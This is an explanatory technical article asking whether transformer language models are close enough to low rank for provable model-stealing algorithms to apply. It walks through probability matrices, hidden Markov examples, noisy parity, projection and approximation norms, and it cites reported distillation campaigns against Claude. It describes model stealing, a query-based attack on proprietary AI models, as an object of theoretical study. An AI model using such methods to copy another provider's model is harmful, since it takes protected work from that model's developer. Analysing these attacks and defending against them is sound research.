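# Are transformer language models close enough to low rank for provable model stealing?

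## The matrix behind the question, and the ideas needed to read it

Model stealing means copying a machine-learning model without access to its internals. The copier sends the model inputs, called queries, and uses the outputs either to work out the model's hidden parameters or to build a second model that behaves the same way. Language models, which predict how a piece of text continues, are an obvious target because many companies sell access to large ones over the internet but keep the parameters secret. Nearly all of these large models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and have billions of parameters.

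Developers already copy models through queries on a large scale, usually by distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that newer defences have cut the data harvested by such campaigns by around 90 to 99%.

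Distillation comes with no guarantee, because the copier finds out how good the new model is only after training it. Some theorists want an algorithm with a proof that a manageable number of queries yields a copy whose outputs have nearly the same probabilities as the original's. Liu and Moitra (2024) proved a theorem of this kind in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*. It guarantees a copy of the model's behaviour, without recovering its parameters. Nobody expects to recover billions of parameters from queries, as Khilar (2026) remarks in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, although Carlini and colleagues did recover the final layer of some commercial models. The theorem covers only models for which a certain matrix, built from the model's own probabilities, has low rank. We can measure whether transformers meet a condition of this sort, using a little probability and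 linear algebra.

### Prefixes, continuations and the probability matrix

A language model takes in and outputs tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Liu and Moitra ignore the network and treat the model as a probability distribution over all token sequences of some fixed length T, so each sequence has a probability and the probabilities add up to one.

We can cut each sequence after its first t tokens into a prefix and a continuation (many papers say "history" and "future"). Given a prefix h, the model assigns each continuation f a probability, Pr(f | h), one token at a time. If a model gives "sat" a probability of 0.2 after "the cat", and "down" a probability of 0.5 after "the cat sat", then the continuation "sat down" has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 after the prefix "the cat".

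The probability matrix has a row for each prefix h, a column for each continuation f, and the entry Pr(f | h) where they meet. Each row adds up to one. There is a separate matrix for each place the sequence can be cut into a prefix and a continuation. Liu and Moitra swap the rows and columns, and *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) also includes continuations that stop short of the full length T. Neither choice affects the rank, because swapping rows and columns preserves it and the column for a short continuation is the sum of the columns for the full-length continuations that begin with it.

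The table is too big to write down. OLMo, an openly released family of models, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*). Prefixes of only two tokens would need ten billion rows, and each further token multiplies that number by another 100,000. Any measurement on a real model therefore uses a sample of rows and columns.

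Singh, James and Rudary (2012) used the same matrix outside language modelling, in *Predictive State Representations*, to describe any process that emits a stream of observations. They stressed that the matrix is the process itself, not a model of it. Every language model also has a probability matrix, whatever its architecture, so only a limit on the matrix's rank restricts which models are covered.

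### Rank, and what it is good for

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. If every row is a multiple of a single row, the rank is 1.

*The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD) and Low-Rank Matrix Approximations* (Roughgarden and Valiant, 2017) presents a puzzle in which the reader must complete a table of five rows and three columns from only seven of its fifteen entries. The missing entries can't be determined without more information, but they all can once the reader knows that the rows are multiples of one another. For example, one row has 8 in the middle column, and another has 12 in the middle and 6 at the end, so the first row must be two-thirds of the second and end in 4. Similarly, a stealing algorithm can query only a tiny share of the prefixes, and low rank lets it infer the rows it didn't query.

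A low-rank table also takes less space to store. A matrix with m rows, n columns and rank k is the product of an m-by-k matrix and a k-by-n matrix, so k(m + n) numbers describe it fully. For a million rows, a million columns and rank 10, that is 20 million numbers instead of a trillion.

Exact rank is fragile, though. Adding a little random noise to every entry almost always raises the rank to the largest value the matrix's shape allows, even though nothing important has changed. Singular values are less sensitive to noise. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-1 matrices of unit size, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. These weights are the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and the number of them above zero is the rank. Keeping only the k largest terms gives the best rank-k approximation when error is measured by the Frobenius norm, which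 is the square root of the sum of the squared entrywise differences.

The matrix in the second column below has singular values 20, 4, 0.4 and 0.

| Row | Original matrix | Best rank-2 approximation | Best rank-1 approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1, 5.9, 4.1, 3.9 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 2 | 5.9, 6.1, 3.9, 4.1 | 6, 6, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 3 | 4.1, 3.9, 6.1, 5.9 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
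| 4 | 3.9, 4.1, 5.9, 6.1 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Frobenius error | 0 | 0.4 | 4.02 |

Its exact rank is 3, but we can treat it as rank 2 if we tolerate an error of 0.1 in each entry, or as rank 1 if we tolerate 1.1. The errors in the last row come from the singular values that each approximation drops. The rank-2 approximation drops 0.4, so its error is 0.4. The rank-1 approximation drops both 4 and 0.4, so its error is the square root of 4² + 0.4². "Approximately low rank" is therefore meaningful only when we specify how much error is allowed and how to measure it.

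### A two-state hidden Markov model

Hidden Markov models are the simplest language models with a low-rank probability matrix. In the lecture slides *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, Moitra calls them in some sense the original language model and traces them to Claude Shannon's 1951 work. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a fixed number of states, which an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a random token, with probabilities that depend on the current state, and then moves at random to a next state, which may be the same one.

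A simple example is a model with two states and a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. It starts in each state with probability 1/2. In state 1 it emits a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4, and in state 2 these probabilities are swapped. After each token it stays in the same state with probability 3/4 and switches with probability 1/4.

Suppose an observer somehow knew that the model was in state 1. The next token is then a with probability 3/4. The one after it is a with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, because the model may have switched in between. The continuation aa therefore has probability 3/4 × 5/8 = 15/32, or about 0.469. The other three continuations work the same way, and so does state 2:

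| If the state is | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.156 | 0.094 |
| State 2 | 0.094 | 0.156 | 0.281 | 0.469 |

A real observer sees only the prefix, and has to infer from it how likely each state is. Take the prefix aa. The chance of state 1 begins at 1/2. Seeing an a raises it to 3/4, and the possible switch then pulls it back to 5/8. The other a raises it to 5/6, and another possible switch leaves it at 2/3. So after aa the continuation begins from state 1 with probability 2/3 and from state 2 with probability 1/3, and the row for aa is two-thirds of the state 1 row plus one-third of the state 2 row. Its first entry, for example, is 2/3 × 0.469 + 1/3 × 0.094 = 0.344. Here is the full probability matrix for two-token prefixes and two-token continuations, with the chance of state 1 alongside:

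| Prefix | Chance of state 1 | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2/3 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.198 | 0.219 |
| ab | 3/7 | 0.254 | 0.210 | 0.228 | 0.308 |
| ba | 4/7 | 0.308 | 0.228 | 0.210 | 0.254 |
| bb | 1/3 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.240 | 0.344 |

All four rows differ, but each is a mixture of the same two rows, so the rank is 2. This argument applies to text of any length. With prefixes and continuations of ten tokens each, the matrix is 1,024 by 1,024 and its rank is still 2.

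Kakade and colleagues prove the general statement in the same way. Given the hidden state, the later tokens are independent of the earlier ones, so the probability matrix is the product of two tables. The first gives the probability of each state after each prefix, and the second gives the probability of each continuation from each state. With S states, the rank is at most S.

The learner never sees the hidden states, but it can use well-chosen prefixes in their place. In the example, the prefixes aa and bb replace the two states. The row for ab equals 2/7 of the row for aa plus 5/7 of the row for bb, and the learner can estimate both of those rows by querying the model.

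Low-rank models are a wider class than small hidden Markov models. Kakade and colleagues point out that the rank can be far smaller than the number of states. Singh and colleagues cite a process from Herbert Jaeger whose matrix has rank 3, although no hidden Markov model with finitely many states reproduces it. Rows of a low-rank matrix may combine with negative coefficients, whereas the probabilities of hidden states can't be negative. A transformer could therefore in principle satisfy the rank condition without having anything like a short list of hidden states.

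### Logits, softmax and distances between distributions

At each step, a transformer computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of these exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so theorists fix the constant. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines each token's logit as the logarithm of its probability minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary, so that the logits average zero.

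One can therefore build tables of logits as well as tables of probabilities, and the two may have quite different ranks, so a result about the rank of one need not hold for the other. For example, suppose three prefixes have logits (0, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, 2) over a three-token vocabulary. Every row is a multiple of (−1, 0, 1), so the rank is 1. Raising 2 to the power of each entry, which works here just as the usual exponential would, gives the rows (1, 1, 1), (1/2, 1, 2) and (1/4, 1, 4). None of these is a linear combination of the other two, so the rank is 3. Softmax then divides each row by its total, which only rescales the row and leaves the rank at 3.

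Comparing a model with a low-rank copy also calls for a way to say how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a model and its copy both predict the token after "my pet is a":

| Token | Model's logit | Model's probability | Copy's logit | Copy's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.611 | 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.4 |
| dog | 0.388 | 0.4 | 0.231 | 0.4 |
| newt | −0.999 | 0.1 | −0.462 | 0.2 |

The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, here 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. The total variation distance is half of that, 0.1, and equals the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. Here the event "the token is cat" has probability 0.5 under the model and 0.4 under the copy, and no other event has a larger difference. The stealing theorems guarantee a small total variation distance between the model's and the copy's distributions over whole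 sequences of T tokens.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over tokens drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. From the model to the copy, it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.042. From the copy to the model, it is about 0.049, so the order of the distributions matters. We can also compare the logits directly. The largest gap is 0.54, for "newt", the token to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

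### The steps of the test

To test whether a stealing theorem covers a transformer, we first identify which matrix the theorem requires to have low rank, and whether exactly or only approximately. We then choose an error measure, since the same matrix can be close to low rank in one measure and far from it in another. Next, we sample prefixes and continuations, fill in the probability matrix, and measure how well low-rank matrices fit it. We do the same with the logits, both for the single next token and for the extended logit matrix, whose columns also include longer continuations. Finally, we compare the measured error with the error that the proofs can tolerate.

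## What the stealing theorems require of a model

Liu and Moitra call a model of T-token texts a rank-S distribution if, for every t from 1 to T − 1, the probability matrix for the cut after token t has rank at most S. With a vocabulary of O tokens, this matrix has Oᵗ rows and Oᵀ⁻ᵗ columns.

The condition is easy to meet near the ends of the text. After the first token the matrix has only O rows, and before the last token it has only O columns, so its rank can't exceed O. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 20 tokens, the matrix halfway through has 10⁵⁰ rows and 10⁵⁰ columns, and a rank of a few thousand would be remarkably low. A higher rank at any one cut raises S for the whole model. The definition also allows no error, so a matrix that differs from a rank-S matrix by only a billionth, but has a higher rank itself, does not count as rank S.

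### The theorem

Liu and Moitra's result, published in June 2025 at STOC, a leading theory conference, assumes that the learner can make conditional queries to a rank-S distribution. For any error η between 0 and 1, their algorithm makes a number of queries polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, and runs in polynomial time. With probability at least 1 − η it outputs a description of a distribution within total variation distance η of the model. A second algorithm then draws texts from that description without querying the model again.

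The guarantee is strong because the distance applies to whole texts. Errors at single tokens can add up along a text, so for 1,000 tokens, the simplest way to reach η = 0.01 overall is to keep the error in each next-token distribution within 0.00001.

"Polynomial" means only that the computation required does not grow exponentially with the length of the text. The last step of the proof sets a working accuracy of (0.1η/T)¹⁰, which is 10⁻⁵⁰ for η = 0.1 and 1,000 tokens. The number of continuations to sample grows at least with the inverse square of this accuracy, so it passes 10¹⁰⁰. Nobody could run the algorithm as written on a commercial model. The theorem shows that low rank makes it possible to avoid exponential growth, and later work may find smaller exponents.

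### Where the proof uses low rank

Suppose for now that the learner can read rows of the matrix without error. At each cut, every other row is a linear combination of some S rows. The learner needs S rows that do this with small coefficients, because large coefficients magnify any error in the rows. The prefixes for such rows form a spanner. A spanner with coefficients between −1 and 1 always exists, because the S rows that enclose the largest volume give one. If some other row needed a coefficient of 3 on one of them, swapping it in for that row would triple the volume.

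For each cut, the learner stores the spanning prefixes and the next-token probabilities after each of them. It also needs a way to move to the next cut. If h is a spanning prefix and o a token, then ho is a prefix one token longer, and its row is a combination of the spanning rows at the next cut, with coefficient β(ho, g) on the spanning prefix g. With S = 100 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the learner stores a billion coefficients per cut, which is a lot but far less than storing 10⁵⁰ rows.

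The copy now writes a text one token at a time. Let x be the text so far and α(h) the coefficients that build its row from the spanning rows. The same coefficients give the next-token probabilities:

Pr(o | x) = Σₕ α(h) × Pr(o | h)

After drawing a token o, the copy updates its coefficients:

α′(g) = Σₕ α(h) × [Pr(o | h) / Pr(o | x)] × β(ho, g)

The fraction in brackets applies Bayes' rule, increasing the weight of spanning prefixes after which o was likely. The β then expresses the result in terms of the spanning rows of the next cut.

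We can show one step with the two-state hidden Markov model from the previous section. In that model, aa and bb span the two-token prefixes, and the row for ab is 2/7 times the row for aa plus 5/7 times the row for bb. For three-token prefixes, we use aaa and bbb as the spanner. One stored fact is that the row for bba is 0.64 times the row for aaa plus 0.36 times the row for bbb. Suppose the text so far is ab.

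1. The token a has probability 7/12 after aa and 5/12 after bb. After ab it therefore has probability 2/7 × 7/12 + 5/7 × 5/12 = 13/28, or about 0.464.
2. Suppose the copy draws a. The weight on aa becomes 2/7 × (7/12) / (13/28) = 14/39, and the weight on bb becomes 25/39. The row for aba is thus 14/39 of the row for aaa plus 25/39 of the row for bba.
3. Since bba is not in the spanner, the copy replaces it. The coefficient on aaa becomes 14/39 + 25/39 × 0.64 = 10/13, and the coefficient on bbb becomes 25/39 × 0.36 = 3/13.

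From these two numbers, the copy computes a probability of 0.548 for another a, the same as in the hidden Markov model, though the learner never queried ab or aba. This is possible because the rank is low. Otherwise, the list of coefficients would have to grow with the number of prefixes.

### How errors multiply, and how projection stops them

A real learner estimates all of these quantities from samples, so the copy applies the update formula T times with slightly wrong numbers. Both the coefficients and the errors can grow by some factor at every step. If the factor is 2, an error of one millionth exceeds 1 after 20 tokens.

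A natural remedy is to correct the row after each update by replacing it with the nearest combination of the spanner's rows that has bounded coefficients. This works badly if "nearest" means smallest L1 distance. Suppose there are four continuations and the spanning rows are (0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45). The true row is their average, with 0.25 in every place. The learner's noisy estimate is (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25), at distance 0.2 from the truth. No mixture of the spanning rows is closer to the estimate than 0.2, but several are tied at that distance, so the correction may choose (0.35, 0.15, 0.35, 0.15). That row is 0.4 from the truth, which is double the original error, and the error can double again at the next token.

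Liu and Moitra instead choose the row with the smallest KL divergence to the estimate, among those that the spanner can build. If the set of allowed rows is convex and contains the true row, then the divergence from the true row to the chosen one is never larger than the divergence from the true row to the estimate. The correction step can therefore no longer amplify the error. In the example, the chosen row is roughly (0.302, 0.198, 0.302, 0.198), and the divergence from the true row falls from 0.044 to 0.022. Each token still introduces a small new error, mostly because the learner works with a sample of the columns. These errors add, so the total error for a text of T tokens is T times one token's error instead of something like 2ᵀ times.

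In exchange, the copy must solve a convex optimisation problem for every token it generates. The problem is convex because rows of probabilities combine linearly. That linearity fails for logits, so Golowich and colleagues had to replace this step in their theorem about logits.

### What breaks when the rank is not exact

The learner can't read a row with 10⁵⁰ entries, so it builds a smaller table. It samples n prefixes from the model, then samples continuations after each of them, d in total. It estimates the probability of every continuation after every prefix, including prefixes the continuation wasn't sampled from, by querying one token at a time and multiplying the frequencies. It estimates each next-token distribution only once and reuses the result, so that all the estimates are probabilities under a single distribution close to the model.

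Noise pushes the rows of this table slightly off the S-dimensional space containing the true rows. The learner therefore computes a singular value decomposition, ignores the directions with very small singular values, and picks a spanner from what is left. Liu and Moitra prove that if every row of the suitably rescaled table lies within Euclidean distance γ of some S-dimensional space, then at most S rows span all of them with coefficients up to 2 and L1 error at most 3γS√(nd). With 10,000 prefixes, 10,000 continuations and S = 10, this bound is 300,000γ.

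In the theorem this factor is harmless, because γ comes entirely from sampling noise and the learner can shrink it with more queries. A model that is only approximately low rank adds a second error, its distance from rank S, which more queries cannot reduce. If a moderate S is enough, the learner could raise S until this distance is small enough, but that would take more resources. The theorem as stated allows no fixed error, and finding how much the proofs can tolerate takes a separate calculation.

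### The earlier theorem and its fidelity condition

Kakade and colleagues posed the problem of learning low-rank distributions from conditional queries, and they solved parts of it. In their first theorem the learner has a stronger kind of access: it names a prefix and a continuation and receives the exact probability. Any distribution of rank r is then learnable in polynomial time. (They state this for a vocabulary of two tokens, for simplicity.)

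The method extends Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm, which learns a finite automaton by asking about strings of its choice. The learner starts with one prefix and one continuation per cut, builds a candidate copy, and compares the copy's predictions with the model's on sampled texts. Each mismatch yields a new prefix and a new continuation that raise the rank of the stored table by one. Since the rank at each of the T cuts is at most r, this can happen at most about rT times. The bound also depends on exact rank, so if a matrix has tiny contributions in very many directions, it no longer guarantees that the search will end quickly.

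Their second theorem uses only sampled continuations, and it needs an extra condition that they call fidelity, because the learner finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations with noisy entries. If the rows differ only slightly in some direction, the noise hides the difference, and solving the system magnifies the noise.

Fidelity measures the strength of the weakest direction in the probability matrix. Its definition rescales the matrix by multiplying each row by the square root of its prefix's probability and dividing each column by the square root of that continuation's average probability over a chosen set of prefixes. The distribution has fidelity Δ if, at every cut, some set of at most 1/Δ prefixes makes the square of the rescaled matrix's smallest non-zero singular value at least Δ. The number of queries is polynomial in 1/Δ, the rank, the length, the vocabulary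 size and the accuracy. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and for those the theorem gives no useful bound.

Kakade and colleagues suspected that fidelity was unnecessary and left removing it as an open problem. The obvious idea was to ignore the directions with small singular values. They noted that this would work if the distribution stayed low rank afterwards, much as one might approximate a hidden Markov model by one with fewer states, but they did not know whether it would stay low rank.

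One difficulty is that the matrices at neighbouring cuts share entries, because the probability of o followed by f after h is Pr(o | h) times the probability of f after ho. Trimming each matrix to low rank separately can make the matrices inconsistent with each other, and it can also produce negative "probabilities". In either case, no single model generates the resulting matrices.

Liu and Moitra solved the open problem differently. They start from a distribution that is exactly low rank and control the errors by projection, so their proof does not depend on whether trimming is safe. That question still matters for transformers, because the natural way to find a nearby low-rank model is to trim the small directions.

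### Why the learner must choose the prefixes

A low-rank model can still be hard to learn from its ordinary output. The standard example is noisy parity. The model writes T − 1 uniformly random bits, then a final bit that is 1 if a secret subset of the earlier positions holds an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. With probability α, the final bit is flipped.

Take T = 4, let the secret positions be the first and the third, and set α = 0.1. The probability matrix after two bits is:

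| Prefix | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The matrix has only two different rows, because the continuation depends on the prefix only through the parity of its secret bits. This holds for any length and at any cut, so the rank is never above 2. Kakade and colleagues state a looser bound of 2T, but their proof contains this argument. They generate noisy parity with a hidden Markov model that has 4T states, far more than the rank.

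Now suppose the learner only sees finished texts. The first T − 1 bits are coin flips, and the last bit also looks like one unless the learner compares it with the parity of the secret subset. With 100 positions there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, about 10³⁰. If α were zero, the learner could treat each text as a linear equation and solve for the subset. Noise makes some of the equations wrong, and computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can then find the subset.

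A learner that can choose prefixes avoids this difficulty. Kakade and colleagues point out that it can query a prefix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, then read the last bit. That bit is usually 1 if the position of the 1 belongs to the secret subset and usually 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.1, querying each of the 100 positions 25 times and taking the majority determines which ones are in the subset. This takes 2,500 queries, and the chance of any mistake is below one in 10,000. The stealing algorithm uses the same effect in its β coefficients, since appending a 1 at a secret position switches the row to the other one and appending it anywhere else leaves the row unchanged.

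These helpful prefixes are 100 strings out of 2¹⁰⁰, so they almost never appear in the model's own output. Someone who tries to copy a model from other people's conversations with it therefore faces the hard case, even if the model's rank is low. Golowich and colleagues show that a model of logit rank 2 can also encode noisy parity, so theorems about logits let the learner choose prefixes too.

Noisy parity also has reasonable fidelity, (1 − 2α)²/2, which is 0.32 for α = 0.1. It drops to 0.0002 at α = 0.49, where the last bit hardly depends on the secret.

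### What to check in a real model

For Liu and Moitra's theorem to cover a transformer, the following must hold.

1. The low-rank matrix is the one with the probabilities of whole continuations. A low-rank table of logits does not count, and neither does a low-rank table of next-token probabilities. In noisy parity, every bit before the last has probability 1/2 after every prefix, so the next-token table has rank 1 at all those cuts and reveals nothing about the secret.

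2. The continuations run to the end of the text. Leaving out some rows or columns can lower the rank but never raise it, so a test with short continuations or a few thousand sampled prefixes gives a lower bound on S. Such a test can show that S must be large. It cannot by itself prove that S is small.

3. The same S holds at every cut, and it stays manageable as texts get longer. A rank that doubles with each extra token may look small at five tokens, but the number of queries then grows exponentially with length.

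4. The condition covers all prefixes, including ones that nobody would write. The learner itself visits fewer: texts sampled from the model, spanning prefixes with each possible token appended, and sampled prefixes joined to continuations that came from other prefixes. The joined texts can be as odd as half a recipe followed by the end of a court ruling. A faithful test has to fill in those entries too, which measurements on ordinary text alone would miss.

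5. The learner can submit any string of tokens and receive a random continuation from the model's own distribution. It doesn't need logits. But it does need to continue from partial outputs of its choosing, and a chat service that won't let users write the opening of the model's reply doesn't offer that. If the service changes the sampling, for instance by dropping unlikely tokens, then the matrix to test is that of the altered distribution.

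## Choosing what "approximately low rank" means

Even tiny irregularities raise a matrix's exact rank, so the useful measure for a trained transformer is how close its probability matrix is to a matrix of low rank. The answer depends on which norm combines the differences between the two matrices into a single number, and on whether we count every possible string of tokens as a prefix or only typical ones.

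### A model that copies

A model that writes m random bits and then repeats them has a full-rank probability matrix at the midpoint. Each m-bit prefix has exactly one possible continuation, a copy of itself, so the matrix has a 1 where the continuation equals the prefix and a 0 everywhere else. This is the identity matrix with n = 2ᵐ rows, so its rank is n. For m = 20 the rank is 1,048,576, and each further bit doubles it.

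Liu and Moitra's theorem gives no useful bound for this model, because its query bound grows with the rank. The model is still trivial to steal, because anyone who reads a few of its texts can guess the rule. Low rank is therefore sufficient for efficient stealing but not necessary. The example concerns only the probability matrix, since Golowich and colleagues show that a model of low logit rank can copy.

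### Largest error in any entry

Alon, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *The Approximate Rank of a Matrix and its Algorithmic Applications*, define the ε-rank of a matrix as the smallest rank of any matrix that differs from it by at most ε in every entry. For the 20-bit copying model and ε = 0.1, a rank of about 5,550 is enough. The construction uses random signs:

1. Give each of the n bit strings its own list of r random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
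2. For each prefix and continuation, multiply their two lists place by place and enter the average of the r products. On the diagonal a list meets itself, so the entry is exactly 1. Elsewhere the entry is an average of r coin flips, which is usually close to 0.
3. The resulting table is the product of an n-by-r matrix and an r-by-n matrix, so its rank is at most r.
4. For any one pair of different strings, the average lands further than ε from 0 with probability at most 2 exp(−rε²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is below n² exp(−rε²/2). At r = 4 ln n / ε² this bound equals 1, so at least one choice of signs works for every pair.

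With ln n = 13.86 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a rank of 5,545. *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix* (Malykhin, 2024) states the same result as an error of 2√(ln n / r) and traces it to a 1974 paper by B. S. Kashin. For 40 bits, the exact rank is over a trillion, but a rank of about 11,100 achieves an error of 0.1.

Random signs are close to optimal. In *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, Alon proves that the rank must be at least a constant times ln n / (ε² ln(1/ε)) when ε lies between 1/√n and 1/2. For fixed ε, this bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rows, n.

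### L1 error in each row

However, adding up the errors along a row shows that the random-sign matrix of rank 5,550 is worthless as an approximation to the model's distributions. A typical off-diagonal entry is wrong by about 0.011, and each row has over a million such entries, so the L1 error of a row is about 11,200. A row of zeros would have an error of only 1, and two probability distributions are never more than 2 apart in L1 distance.

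No other matrix of that rank does much better. Suppose n rows are probability distributions with disjoint supports, meaning no continuation has positive probability in more than one of them. Then the average L1 distance from these rows to any r-dimensional space V of rows is at least 1 − r/n.

1. Group the columns according to which row uses them, and add up the entries within each group. Columns that no row uses can go into any group. Row i becomes uᵢ, which has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Adding entries together can cancel differences but never enlarge them, so no L1 distance grows. The space V becomes a space W of dimension at most r, and it suffices to bound the distance from the uᵢ to W.

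2. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the vectors perpendicular to W. The vector Puᵢ has length at most 1, so none of its entries exceeds 1 in size. Now take any w in W and compute the inner product of uᵢ − w with Puᵢ. Since w is perpendicular to Puᵢ, the result is Pᵢᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of P. But an inner product with a vector whose entries are at most 1 can't exceed the L1 norm of the other vector. So the L1 distance from uᵢ to w is at least Pᵢᵢ, whichever w we choose. (This step is called duality, because a vector from outside W certifies the distance to W.)

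3. The diagonal entries of an orthogonal projection add up to the dimension of the space it projects onto, which here is at least n − r. Dividing by n gives 1 − r/n.

*Widths and rigidity of unconditional sets and random vectors* (Malykhin and Ryutin, 2024) uses this combination of duality and trace for a much wider class of vectors and norms. The bound is exact for disjoint rows. If V contains r of the rows, those have no error and the others have an error of 1, so memorising r rows is optimal.

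For the 20-bit copying model, the measures compare as follows.

| Error measure | Best error at rank 5,550 | Error of an all-zero matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | at most 0.1 | 1 |
| Frobenius error, as a share of the matrix's own Frobenius norm | 0.997 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square error per entry | 0.00097 | 0.00098 |
| L1 error, averaged over rows | 0.995 | 1 |
| L1 error of the worst row | 1 | 1 |

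The second and third rows of the table contain the same Frobenius error. It looks enormous when divided by the norm of the matrix but negligible when spread over a trillion entries, so it is hard to interpret until we compare it with the error of a trivial approximation. The last row follows from a theorem of Tikhomirov that Malykhin and Ryutin cite. In the worst case, even an approximation of rank 1,048,575, one short of full, leaves some row of the matrix with an L1 error of 1.

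Malykhin and Ryutin also show which norms make the n × n identity matrix hard to approximate at low rank. They measure the error in a row by raising the absolute differences to a power q, adding them, and taking the q-th root. For q between 1 and 2, every matrix of rank well below n is far from the identity. For any q above 2, the error can go to zero as n grows, even with a rank that is a vanishing fraction of n.

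### Extending the bound to realistic rows

The bound is stronger if the approximating rows must themselves be probability distributions. After the grouping step, they form an n-by-n matrix of non-negative numbers whose rows each sum to 1. Its eigenvalues are at most 1 in absolute value, and at most r of them are non-zero, so its diagonal entries sum to at most r. The total variation distance between uᵢ and the i-th row is 1 minus the i-th diagonal entry. The average total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − r/n, and the average L1 distance is at least 2(1 − r/n).

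We can also average the error over prefixes, weighting each by its probability. The numbers 1 − Pᵢᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to at most r, so their weighted sum is at most the combined probability of the r likeliest prefixes. The weighted average L1 error is therefore at least 1 minus that combined probability. This error can be small only if a few prefixes have most of the probability.

Real continuations rarely identify their prefix with certainty, so the rows of a transformer's matrix overlap a little. Suppose that every pair of rows has total variation distance at least 1 − e. Assign each continuation to the row that gives it the highest probability. Row i can place at most e of its probability on continuations assigned to any one other row, because that amount is part of the overlap between the two rows. In total, it places at most (n − 1)e outside its own group. After grouping,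 row i is within L1 distance 2(n − 1)e of uᵢ, so the average error is at least

1 − r/n − 2(n − 1)e.

With 1,000 prefixes, e = 0.00001 and r = 100, the bound is 0.88. With e = 0.001, the last term is about 2 and the bound is useless, even though any two rows are still almost disjoint. In that case we can measure the misplaced probability directly. We pick one of the n prefixes at random, sample a continuation, and guess the prefix that makes the continuation most likely. If the guess is wrong with probability q, the same proof gives a bound of 1 − r/n − 2q.

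Some degree of near-disjointness is essential. Equal singular values make the Frobenius error large at every low rank, but they do not guarantee a large L1 error, as Malykhin (2026) shows in *Low-dimensional approximation of uniformly bounded orthonormal systems*. His theorem applies to a variant of the copying model that writes m random bits, then m more random bits chosen so that the number of positions where both halves have a 1 is even. After any prefix except all zeros, half of the continuations have probability 2/n and the others have probability 0. The rows for any two of these prefixes are at total variation distance 1/2.

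Up to an added constant and a scale factor, this probability matrix is a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, which has entries of +1 and −1 and orthogonal rows. If the allowed error in each entry is a tenth of that entry's deviation from 1/n, the bound of Alon and colleagues requires a rank of about 0.99n. Malykhin proves that, for some small positive a, a rank of n^(1−a) leaves an L1 error that shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n as n grows. The Walsh–Hadamard matrix is therefore harder to approximate entry by entry than in L1, and the opposite is true of the identity matrix.

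This result doesn't help a thief much, because n^(1−a) is still exponential in the length of the text. Malykhin also proves that any small fixed L1 error requires rank at least on the order of √n. But the result matters for anyone testing a transformer, because neither a slow decay of singular values nor a moderate distance between rows proves that the matrix is far from low rank in L1.

### Why entrywise closeness says little about long text

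In the copying model each row has one entry of 1, so the entrywise measure at least rules out a matrix of zeros as an approximation. It doesn't rule one out for ordinary text. If a model gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.5, which is high for ordinary text, the whole continuation has probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. When all the continuations are this unlikely, a matrix of zeros is within 10⁻¹⁵ of the model in every entry, although it has rank 0 and contains no information about the model.

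An entrywise guarantee is meaningful only when the allowed error, multiplied by the number of columns, is small. For the copying model, an error that small rules out any reduction in rank. Alon starts from the fact that a matrix has full rank if the absolute value of each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. So any n × n matrix that differs from the identity by less than 1/n in every entry has rank n. At 20 bits, n is 1,048,576, so an allowed error of one in two million forces the rank to be 1,048,576.

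The entrywise measure suits other problems better. Alon and colleagues apply it to two-player games, where changing every payoff by at most ε changes a player's expected payoff by at most ε. With a language model, we care about the probability of events such as "the continuation mentions Paris", which is a sum over a huge number of columns, so small errors in those columns can add up to a large one.

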